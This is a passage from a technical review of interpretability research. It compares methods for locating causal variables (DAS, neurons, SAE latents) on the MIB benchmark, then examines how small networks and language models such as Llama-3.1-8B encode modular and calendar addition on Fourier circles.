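| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right choice, ARC | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
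| Letter of the right choice, colours | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Carried one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

SAE latents score below neurons in every row. On Gemma, the gap is smaller for a city's continent and language, where the SAE's best layer is a point ahead, but larger for its country. DAS also did best in the indirect object task on GPT-2, which is scored by error instead of IIA and has no SAE entry.

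A swap that does nothing would score about 50 on the city prompts, because half of them ask about an attribute that the swap should not change. The SAE's score of 57 for a city's country is only slightly better.

For the position of the correct choice, the best SAE layer scores lower than swapping the whole activation on Llama and Gemma (65 against 77 for colours, and 70 against 74 for ARC). A mask over neurons or principal components can reproduce the whole-activation swap by selecting everything, but a mask over SAE latents can't, because the base input's reconstruction error stays in place. This error may therefore contain part of the position variable, although a poorly trained mask would produce the same pattern.

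No method did well on the carry variable. Gemma's scores are at chance, and Llama's best result depends on the choice of pairs. In pairs that differ only in the carry, the carry determines the tens digit of the answer, so a swap can succeed by copying that digit. With random pairs, where this shortcut doesn't work, the swaps failed completely. MIB suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it nonlinearly, for example as an onion code.

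*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes later contest entries that raised several of these scores. On Llama, the best layer's score for a city's country rose from 64 with DAS to 79 with one team's orthogonal method and 78 with its nonlinear method. For language, both methods reached 79, up from 70. For the carry-the-one variable, the orthogonal method's best layer matched DAS at 65. The team submitted no nonlinear result for this variable, where one would have been most informative.

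The nonlinear method also applies its extra network only during training, another reason to doubt that its gains come from a nonlinear encoding. Neither entry used SAE latents. The mixture of factor analyzers may have the strongest unsupervised results on MIB so far, though they cover only two tasks.

### Separate latents with shared effects

An SAE's latents can look well separated by every correlational measure and still fail tests that change them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 382,000 sentences and varying how strongly two of the concepts were correlated.

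Most latents predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the code. But each concept was spread over several latents, and a classifier typically needed about ten before its accuracy levelled off. The researchers therefore expected that changing a latent might not affect its own concept but would rarely disturb the others.

To test this, they took the latent that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and added back the reconstruction error. A probe on the model's last layer measured the change $\Delta_{ij}$ in the log-odds of value $j$ when they changed the latent for value $i$. The selectivity of a latent is

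$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_{ij}|},$$

where the sum covers all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model, so the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine values, however. A typical single side effect was therefore between about a seventh and a half of the intended one.

When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects did not come from interactions between latents. Additive effects don't guarantee isolation, because effects can add perfectly even when each latent changes more than one concept. For example, one latent might raise the log-odds of two concepts by 3 and 1, another by 1 and 3, and both together by 4 and 4.

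This experiment is harsher than an interchange intervention because it sets a latent to five times the highest activation, far outside the normal range. It also changes only one latent, which can't move a concept that is spread over ten. Swapping in values for all ten from a real source might have fewer side effects. All four concepts are categorical, and the researchers suggest testing continuous ones next. Still, the results are a good reason not to infer from correlations that a latent isolates a concept.

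### A good match that never fires

In real models, nobody knows the true features, so a failed swap could be due to either the SAE or the hypothesis. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by using a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each feature to the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if their absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

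The causal test presented one feature at a time and set its matched latent to zero. This had no effect for 2 of the 22 features in a good SAE with 4 active latents, and for 17 of the 22 in a degraded SAE with 13 active latents, because the matched latents for those features had never fired.

The paper's abstract describes these 17 as up to 77% of the features that passed the recovery bar, but they are 77% of all 22 matched pairs. Only one of the 17 had a cosine above 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with fully deterministic training, the good SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22, while the degraded SAE recovered 18 features, 3 of them inert. The experiments still show that a small share of excellent geometric matches have no causal role, including some with a cosine above 0.999.

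These near-perfect matches fail because the toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis. In one pair, the SAE's latent matches both features 1 and 8 almost perfectly if the sign is ignored, but it fires for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Setting it to zero therefore can't affect feature 8. Forcing it to a negative value raises feature 8 in the output by 310 times the average change in other features.

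An interchange intervention would never produce that negative value, because the encoder only outputs positive ones. Swapping this latent would leave feature 8 unchanged, so the test would correctly reject the match. But the SAE might still represent feature 8 with another latent that points in the right direction and has a slightly lower cosine. The audit would miss that latent because it keeps only the closest match.

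Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight positive and eight negative prompts. Seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those never fired, so there are too few to estimate a reliable rate. The toy results in the final version come from one training run per SAE. The planted features are all single directions, so the toy results don't show how tiled curves would behave.

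### Is the comparison with DAS fair?

DAS learns its subspace from the algorithm's answers, so one can object that it is bound to win a test scored on those same answers. MIB accepts this and treats DAS as an upper reference for the unsupervised methods. The benchmark is designed to measure whether a method can match part of a network to a variable that people have already named. It gives no credit for finding a variable nobody had thought of, though finding such variables is the main reason to train an SAE.

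But the objection doesn't explain why SAEs fail to beat neurons, which also get no supervision beyond a learned mask. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because an SAE's mask has many more entries to learn from the same data, and the colour task has only about 100 training examples. But SAEs also did worse than neurons on larger tasks, so a shortage of examples is at most part of the explanation.

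Mueller and colleagues found that SAEs trained on sentences from their task identified the concepts about as well as public SAEs trained on much more general text. Supervised probes did considerably better than either, except when the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. A supervised search is therefore the better choice for a known variable. An SAE can still suggest candidates, but each needs its own interchange test.

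### Learning the algorithm without a hypothesis

A method that discovered variables and their causal roles together would make the comparison less awkward. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, propose one. They start with a table $A$ in which $A_{ij}=1$ if neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$, and assume that a few hidden factors explain all of these influences:

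$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_{k=1}^{m}\big(Q_{ik}\wedge R_{jk}\big).$$

$Q_{ik}=1$ means that factor $k$ depends on neuron $i$, and $R_{jk}=1$ means that factor $k$ affects neuron $j$. Neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$ whenever some factor depends on $i$ and affects $j$. If the network has this structure, they prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the network.

The factors are unique, apart from their order, if each one has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that depends only on it. Even then, the data determine a factor's values only up to relabelling, or up to a change of scale and offset if the factors are linear functions of the neurons.

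On artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least one side of each factor (its inputs or its outputs) was linear. Random rotations of the true factors scored 0.64 to 0.70, which makes the 0.83 less impressive. When both sides were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

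Saulus and colleagues also applied the method to small networks that determine whether a number is divisible by 6, and compared the learned factors with divisibility by 2 and by 3. These networks have 96 hidden neurons, compared with 4,096 numbers per token in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream alone. The method has not been compared with SAEs on MIB or RAVEL, so it doesn't yet change the conclusion about them.

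The anchor condition also excludes some of the codes for which a nonlinear method would be most useful. In the polar plane, both neurons feed both $r$ and $\theta$, so neither variable has a neuron that feeds it alone. Because the two neurons influence exactly the same later neurons, the simplest explanation is a single factor that combines $r$ and $\theta$.

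## How does a network trained on modular addition encode the sum?

Small networks trained on modular addition are test cases whose causal variables are largely known. They take two numbers $a$ and $b$ and return $(a+b) \bmod p$. Since 2023, several groups have worked out how they do this. The networks represent each number as an angle on each of a few circles. At one site, many of the networks mix the sum with the difference $a-b$ so that no linear swap can separate the two. One layer later, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the answer.

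### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized the training pairs but failed on all the others. It answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking.

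The algorithm they found in the trained network uses Fourier features. A Fourier feature encodes a number $t$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wt, \sin wt)$, where $w = 360^\circ k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the frequency. Adding $p$ to $t$ brings the point back to the same place, so adding numbers modulo $p$ amounts to adding angles. The network does this in three steps:

1. It looks up an embedding (a learned vector) for each input, which supplies $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$.
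2. It multiplies these values to get the angle of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score, called a logit, that contains

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc .$$

The last expression is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. It is a weighted sum, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants that the output weights can store, so only the second step has to be nonlinear. A linear network would score each answer by adding a term for $a$ to a term for $b$, so changing $a$ would shift each answer's score by the same amount for every $b$. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that no linear map can solve this task or its generalizations.

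A single frequency seldom gives the correct answer a much higher score than all the others. Modulo 12 with $w = 30^\circ$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Adding a second frequency with $w = 150^\circ$ raises the correct score to 2 and leaves every other answer at 1 or less. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. At $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at $k=35$ it scores $-0.990$.

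Activations and ablations support this algorithm, in addition to the periodic patterns in the weights. The feed-forward layer has 512 neurons, but the output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in it, two for each frequency. Either $\cos w(a+b)$ or $\sin w(a+b)$ explained more than 90% of the variance in the activation along each direction. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73).

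Some of the multiplication happens in attention, the step that moves information between tokens. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of what it reads from $a$ and from $b$. In this network, the weight on $a$ was close to $\tfrac12 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)$ plus a similar sine term, with the rest on $b$. The average then contains the product

$$\alpha\,(\cos wa - \cos wb)(\sin wa - \sin wb),$$

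whose cross terms add up to $-\alpha\sin w(a+b)$. The remaining terms depend on only one of the inputs. Two of the four heads worked this way, and the other two mainly amplified the embeddings.

### Adding the vectors first

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained transformers modulo 59, some of them with attention fixed so that both inputs always got the same weight. These networks also learned circular embeddings, but their attention step could only average them. Leaving out the factor of one half, the result is

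$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The cosine in front depends only on the difference, and its absolute value determines the vector's length. The sum determines the line through the origin on which the vector lies. The table shows an example modulo 12 with $w = 30^\circ$.

| Inputs | Sum modulo 12 | $E_a+E_b$ | Length | Angle | Twice the angle |
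|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | 4 | (0.87, 1.50) | 1.73 | 60° | 120° |
| (0,4) | 4 | (0.50, 0.87) | 1 | 60° | 120° |
| (8,8) | 4 | (−1.00, −1.73) | 2 | 240° | 480°, the same as 120° |
| (0,6) | 6 | (0, 0) | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The vectors for (1,3) and (0,4) point in the same direction but have different lengths. The vector for (8,8) points the opposite way, although the pair has the same sum modulo 12. Its ordinary sum is 16, which is one full turn more than 4, and halving the angle reduces that extra turn to half a turn. Doubling the angle gives $120^\circ$ for all three pairs, which is the angle that represents 4.

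Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm because the points fill a disc instead of lying on its edge, and each answer occupies two opposite slices. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock".

The inputs 0 and 6 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their embeddings add to zero. The same is true of every pair of numbers that differ by 6. These pairs have six different sums, but the sums can't be distinguished in this plane because each pair's embeddings add to the same point. With an odd modulus such as 59, no pair cancels exactly, but some come close.

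One remedy is a second circle with twice the frequency. At $w = 60^\circ$, both 0 and 6 lie at $0^\circ$, so their average is $(1,0)$. Scoring each answer by $-(\cos 30^\circ c,\, \sin 30^\circ c)\cdot(1,0)$ correctly picks 6. Zhong and colleagues found such "accompanying pizzas" in a trained network, though they contributed little to its predictions. Several main frequencies helped more. The network was right 33% of the time with only one of its circles and 91% of the time with three.

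### How the sum becomes linearly readable

A linear readout can't get the sum from the disc because it assigns each answer a single convex region of the plane. The region for 4 would have to contain the points for (2,2) and (8,8), which are exactly opposite each other, so it would also have to contain the origin between them. The regions for the other even sums would have to contain the origin too, which would produce ties and errors.

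Multiplication removes the obstacle. If $(x,y)$ is a point on the disc, then

$$(x^2-y^2,\; 2xy) = 4\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\big(\cos w(a+b),\; \sin w(a+b)\big).$$

This maps (1,3) to $(-1.5, 2.60)$, (0,4) to $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and (8,8) to $(-2, 3.46)$. All three now lie at $120^\circ$, so each one's dot product with $(\cos 30^\circ c,\, \sin 30^\circ c)$ is largest at $c=4$.

ReLU neurons don't compute squares, but two of them can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Because $|\cos\phi| - |\sin\phi|$ is roughly $\cos 2\phi$, the pair

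$$\left(|x|-|y|,\;\; \frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

approximately doubles the angle. For (1,3) it gives $(-0.63, 1.22)$, at $117^\circ$ instead of $120^\circ$. The answers are $30^\circ$ apart, so this error is harmless. The pair (8,8) gives the same angle because absolute values ignore the sign. Zhong and colleagues offer this circuit as a simple example and report that trained networks use a more complicated version.

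Either way, the logits should be close to

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

When the researchers kept one circle at a time, this formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits of a network with constant attention. The clock formula, which lacks the first factor, explained 75%.

The first factor also affects what a swap can isolate. In an ideal clock, the points $(\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$ all lie at distance 1 from the origin, so the plane encodes only the sum. In a pizza, the vector's length still depends on the difference after the angle has doubled. This length doesn't affect which logit is largest under a linear readout, but a linear swap of the plane copies it along with the sum.

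### What swapping the whole plane tests

Suppose we swap the whole plane of $E_a+E_b$ before the network doubles the angle. The base is (2,2), with sum 4, and the source is (1,5), with sum 6. The swap replaces a vector of length 2 at $60^\circ$ with one of length 1 at $90^\circ$. The network then outputs 6, as the causal model predicts. If the later layers depend only on this plane, IIA is as high as the network's ordinary accuracy.

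Such a score shows that the answer depends on this plane. It doesn't show that the network has already computed the sum, because the vector also determines the two inputs, except at the origin. For example, only the numbers 1 and 5 give a vector of length 1 at $90^\circ$. The swap therefore transfers both source numbers, but not their order. The sum is also the network's final answer, so the swap passes as trivially as the "full sum" did in GPT-2.

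An isolating swap would take the angle from the source and keep the length from the base, as in the polar example. This gives a vector of length 2 at $90^\circ$, which is the activation for (3,3). That pair has the source's sum, 6, and the base's difference, 0. The network answers 6 after either swap, so both get the same IIA. But by the pizza formula, the correct logit is proportional to 1 after the isolating swap and to 0.5 after the whole-plane swap.

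If a network uses several frequencies, each has its own plane. Swapping just one plane leaves the others supporting the base's answer, so the swap could fail even though the network uses that plane.

### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead to different algorithms. They trained networks with varying mixes of ordinary and constant attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. They distinguished the two by how much the correct logit depended on $a-b$ and how similarly the logits responded to the two embeddings.

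Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the feed-forward neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs just before the ReLU. In one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, the first two principal components of a group's inputs explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc in both networks.

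The reason lies in the phases of the neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues model a neuron's input as $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\psi)$. If the neuron treats both numbers alike, then $\phi=\psi$, and the expression becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi .$$

Every neuron of that frequency then depends on the same two quantities, the coordinates of the disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group needs four dimensions, $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, and the points form a torus. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, learn a torus. Each input then has its own plane, and no flat subspace encodes only the sum.

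Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention had nearly identical distributions of phases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that all these networks share one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In the networks' algorithm, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the frequencies together leave only one.

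This is good evidence that the disc is common before the ReLU, even with ordinary attention. It is harder to reconcile with the heads that multiplied in Nanda and colleagues' network, which had a different modulus and training setup. Anyone using such a network as a test case should therefore measure the geometry at the chosen site rather than infer it from the architecture.

### Recurrent networks and longer sums

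The Fourier algorithm doesn't depend on attention. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network with 256 state entries to add modulo 113. The same six frequencies dominated its embeddings, hidden states and output weights. For each frequency, Rangamani projected the final state onto the matching output directions and fitted the result with $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$. The relative error was below 2% for all six frequencies.

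Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy above 99%. Accuracy fell to 87% with three removed, 28% with four, 6% with five, and chance with all six. Because of this redundancy, an experimenter who tested one frequency at a time would find that none of them mattered much.

Recurrent networks can also make the running sum a true intermediate variable. Marchetti and colleagues study sequences of $n$ elements from any finite group, a family that includes numbers under modular addition. Their construction multiplies two at a time, using neurons that square their input:

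$$xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big].$$

After each new element, the network's output weights can linearly decode the running result from the state. An interchange on the state after two of three numbers would then test $S$ itself, as in the digit task, because the network still has to add the third number.

A network with one hidden layer has to combine all the inputs at once. For addition modulo 10, Marchetti and colleagues' construction for such a network needs 80 neurons to add three numbers and 28,160 to add ten. The width of their recurrent construction doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. They prove that these efficient solutions exist, but don't prove that training finds them. The trained recurrent networks they examined provide partial evidence that it does, because the weights that update the state mostly kept different frequencies separate.

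### What sparse dictionaries do with the sum

The points of the modulo-12 disc lie along 24 rays from the origin, $15^\circ$ apart, with two opposite rays for each sum. By Dorrell's argument, an ideal SAE with a sparsity penalty and enough latents would learn one latent per ray. The latent at $60^\circ$ would fire for (1,3) and (0,4), the latent at $240^\circ$ would fire for (8,8), and no latent would fire for (0,6).

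In this dictionary, which latent is active gives the sum, and how active it is gives the size of the difference. An interchange can't use this separation, because swapping all 24 latents copies the whole plane, including the length. To change only the sum, the experimenter would have to turn off the base's latent and give its value to the source's latent, which is a different operation from swapping values latent by latent.

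*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a related experiment on a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions between latents. For each neuron and each model input, the penalty favours having a single latent supply most of what the neuron receives. They measured the dominant latent's share of the total, counting positive and negative contributions alike.

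In a small language model trained on children's stories, the average share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and reached 92% with a loss only 25% higher. In the modular addition network, reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%.

The researchers attribute the breakdown to each neuron combining at least a sine and a cosine, both of which the network needs. This fits the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A latent that points along one ray of the disc carries a sine and a cosine in fixed proportion, so a dictionary that tiled the disc finely could in principle supply each neuron from one latent. The breakdown may therefore be due to the dictionary's size or training as well as the network's structure. The researchers also didn't run an interchange test for the sum.

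### How far the answer is known

These networks are useful for testing methods because an experimenter can run every input and, for a small modulus, every pair of base and source inputs. The formulas also give the expected activation after a correct swap, so the experimenter can compare the whole vector and not just the final answer. The same network can also provide a site where the sum is nonlinear and a later one where it is linear, and a good method should tell them apart.

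Researchers still have to check whether each network uses the known algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular embeddings by their strict criterion. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for future work.

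Clocks and pizzas both have circular embeddings, so finding such embeddings doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses either. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embeddings and about 75% in those of feed-forward networks. One of the transformer's five was frequency zero, which is a constant offset. These figures measure only how the networks represent their inputs, not how they combine them.

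Peaks in a Fourier spectrum can occur even when the corresponding remainder is not linearly readable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Convergent Evolution* with a simple construction. They write a number as $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is its last digit, and embed it as $Ar + Bm$. The strength of the peaks at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on $A$. But if $B$ is large, numbers with the same last digit lie so far apart that they mix with numbers ending in other digits, and a linear probe for the last digit does little better than chance. Fu and colleagues name Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. That criticism seems too broad, since Nanda and colleagues also read the sum from specific directions and showed that removing those directions destroyed the network's performance.

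The choice of mathematical coordinates can also hide an algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies when the numbers are ordered by their exponents. In the usual order, the networks seemed to need nearly all frequencies, which suggested a much messier method. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. For example, modulo 7, $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which leaves remainder 5. The network places the exponents on circles and adds them. A search limited to circles of the original numbers would have missed this variable.

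Other work suggests that the Fourier solution arises in more than one setup. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a network identifies which numbers the variables stand for and then adds them. One of its neurons closely matches the theoretical pattern for a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to other groups.

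All of these networks learn a narrow task with an exact mathematical structure. Nanda and colleagues' transformer is devoted to a single circuit, while a language model represents numbers in activations that also encode grammar, topic and much else. Recovering the sum here is a necessary test of a method, but it does not show that the method can find the right plane among thousands of unrelated features or handle a variable that matters only in some contexts.

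## Do language models calculate with the circles found in their activations?

Language models arrange the weekdays and the months in circles, much as small networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers. The best evidence, from Llama-3.1-8B, is that this model finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. It uses circles for the addition, but their periods are numbers such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12, so it doesn't find the answer by rotating halfway around the circle of months.

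### Finding circles among SAE latents

Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles by a general search through SAE latents. When an SAE tiles a circle, clustering its decoder directions should collect the tiles into one group. The search has three steps:

1. Group the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each group, rebuild activations from that group's latents alone, skipping any activation on which none of them fires.
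3. Plot the rebuilt vectors along their main directions of variation, and look for shapes that don't split into simpler features.

For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Mistral 7B had 65,536 latents at layer 8, too many for the same algorithm, so for that model they instead linked each latent's direction to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 groups.

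Besides the circles in GPT-2 described earlier, they found circles of weekdays and months in Mistral, with "winter" falling between December and January on the circle of months. They found no other clear cases in Mistral, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the clustering misses them.

GPT-2 shows that a model can have these circles without being able to calculate with them. It answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

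### Changing the starting day

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did better on the same questions, such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143 right, respectively. Engels and colleagues then tested whether these answers depend on the circle at the token for the starting day or month.

They took the top five principal components of the activations at that token and fitted a linear map from these to a unit circle, with the days or months evenly spaced around it. To change Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's point into the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts:

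$$h_{\text{new}} = \bar h + W^\top P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\text{Thursday}) - P\,W\,\bar h\big).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, $W$ extracts the five components, $P$ maps them to the circle, and $P^{+}$ maps back. This is close to an interchange intervention, but the new value is an ideal point on the circle instead of one recorded from a source input.

In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the token's whole activation with one from a source input. It usually worked better than swapping only the five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, and it could still support the original answer.

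The circle from the SAE clustering worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave an average logit difference of $-2.01$ between the original answer and the new one, compared with $-2.58$ for a circle fitted directly to that layer. A more negative number means a stronger shift. At layer 6, the SAE circle gave $-2.32$, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

Engels and colleagues also placed the activation at many other points in the plane, inside and outside the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, the angle determined which day the model used.

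These experiments are good evidence that the models read the starting day or month from the circle. They don't show how the models then add the offset. The edits lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting value to the last token.

The evidence for what happens next is only correlational. Engels and colleagues took Mistral's layer 25 activations at the last token and subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the offset alone. The remainder formed a clear circle, ordered by the answer. They suggested that the late layers may use the clock or pizza algorithm known from small networks. But a model that had found the answer another way might also form a circle of weekdays just before naming one.

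### August plus six is fourteen

Feucht and colleagues looked for the addition itself in Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours with offsets of up to two full cycles.

The model's errors were the first hint that it doesn't calculate by rotating along a circle. If January is 1, three months after June is $3+6=9$, which doesn't pass the end of the year. The model answered all such month questions correctly, but only 55% of those where the sum exceeded 12. For hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 61%, and for weekdays from 95% to 65%. A circle has no start or end, so a model that rotated along it should be as accurate on four months after November as on four months after January. However, larger sums also tend to involve adding more months, hours or days, which might explain the errors instead.

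DAS then located the addition at the last token. The offset arrives there at about layer 15, and the starting month, day or hour by layer 18. The starting month could be swapped just before layer 18's feed-forward step but much less reliably after it. The same held for the offset and for the other calendar tasks, with 93–99% of swaps before the step succeeding. Just after the step, swapping the answer worked in 85% of pairs for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. In ordinary addition, the sum also became swappable at this step.

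If the model computed the answer by rotating along the circle of months, that circle should be present at the last token in layer 18. Probes found the circle of starting months at the month's own token across the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

Swaps between two questions about months can't show whether the swapped quantity is the number 14 or the month February, because both hypotheses predict the same answer. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped between tasks, using the DAS subspaces of both tasks together.

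If the model treats the swapped quantity as a sum, swapping it from "6+8=" into a month question should make the model answer February. Swaps of this kind gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model normally answers comparable questions correctly.

The reverse swap distinguishes the hypotheses more clearly. With "six months after August" as the source and an ordinary sum as the base, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, as predicted. Across month questions, such swaps gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model returned different numbers for them. The swaps never made the model more likely to name a month.

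Many of the model's mistakes also happened after the addition. For month questions it had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

The swap could carry over the two inputs separately, with the base run adding them later. This may have happened with hours, where the swap into addition already worked well at layer 16, before the addition. This explanation is much weaker for months, where the swap worked best at layer 18, after which the starting month could no longer be swapped cleanly.

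The weekday results are harder to interpret. The swaps fit the hypothesis only if Monday counts as 5, but a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose these numberings to fit the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Circles that hold the sum

To find out how the model represents 14, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of $2\pi(a+b)/T$ for every period $T$ from 1 to 150. They could reliably recover the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes again produced circles when applied to the calendar questions without retraining.

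For six months after August, the positions on four of these circles would be as follows.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° |

In each row, the last angle is the sum of the other two, after removing full turns. Periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so they give 14 and 4 the same position. The model needs more than these three circles to tell February from April, and a circle of period 20 would be enough. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. On the circle of period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart, but on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides.

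To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues set them to a different sum $n'$. They measured the length $r$ of the activation's component in each plane and replaced its coordinates with

$$\alpha r\,\big(\cos(2\pi n'/T),\; \sin(2\pi n'/T)\big).$$

With $\alpha=1$, this would be the polar edit described earlier, but they used $\alpha=10$ to get the strong effects they report. On average, the model then gave the answer for the new sum in all four tasks. Results on individual prompts were less consistent. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

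A footnote in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of this amplification. Components ten times their usual length are far outside the model's normal range. The experiment shows that later layers respond to these directions in the expected way, but it doesn't show that the circles determine the answer when they are their usual size. The edit by Engels and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it averaged away everything outside the circle.

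### The neurons that add

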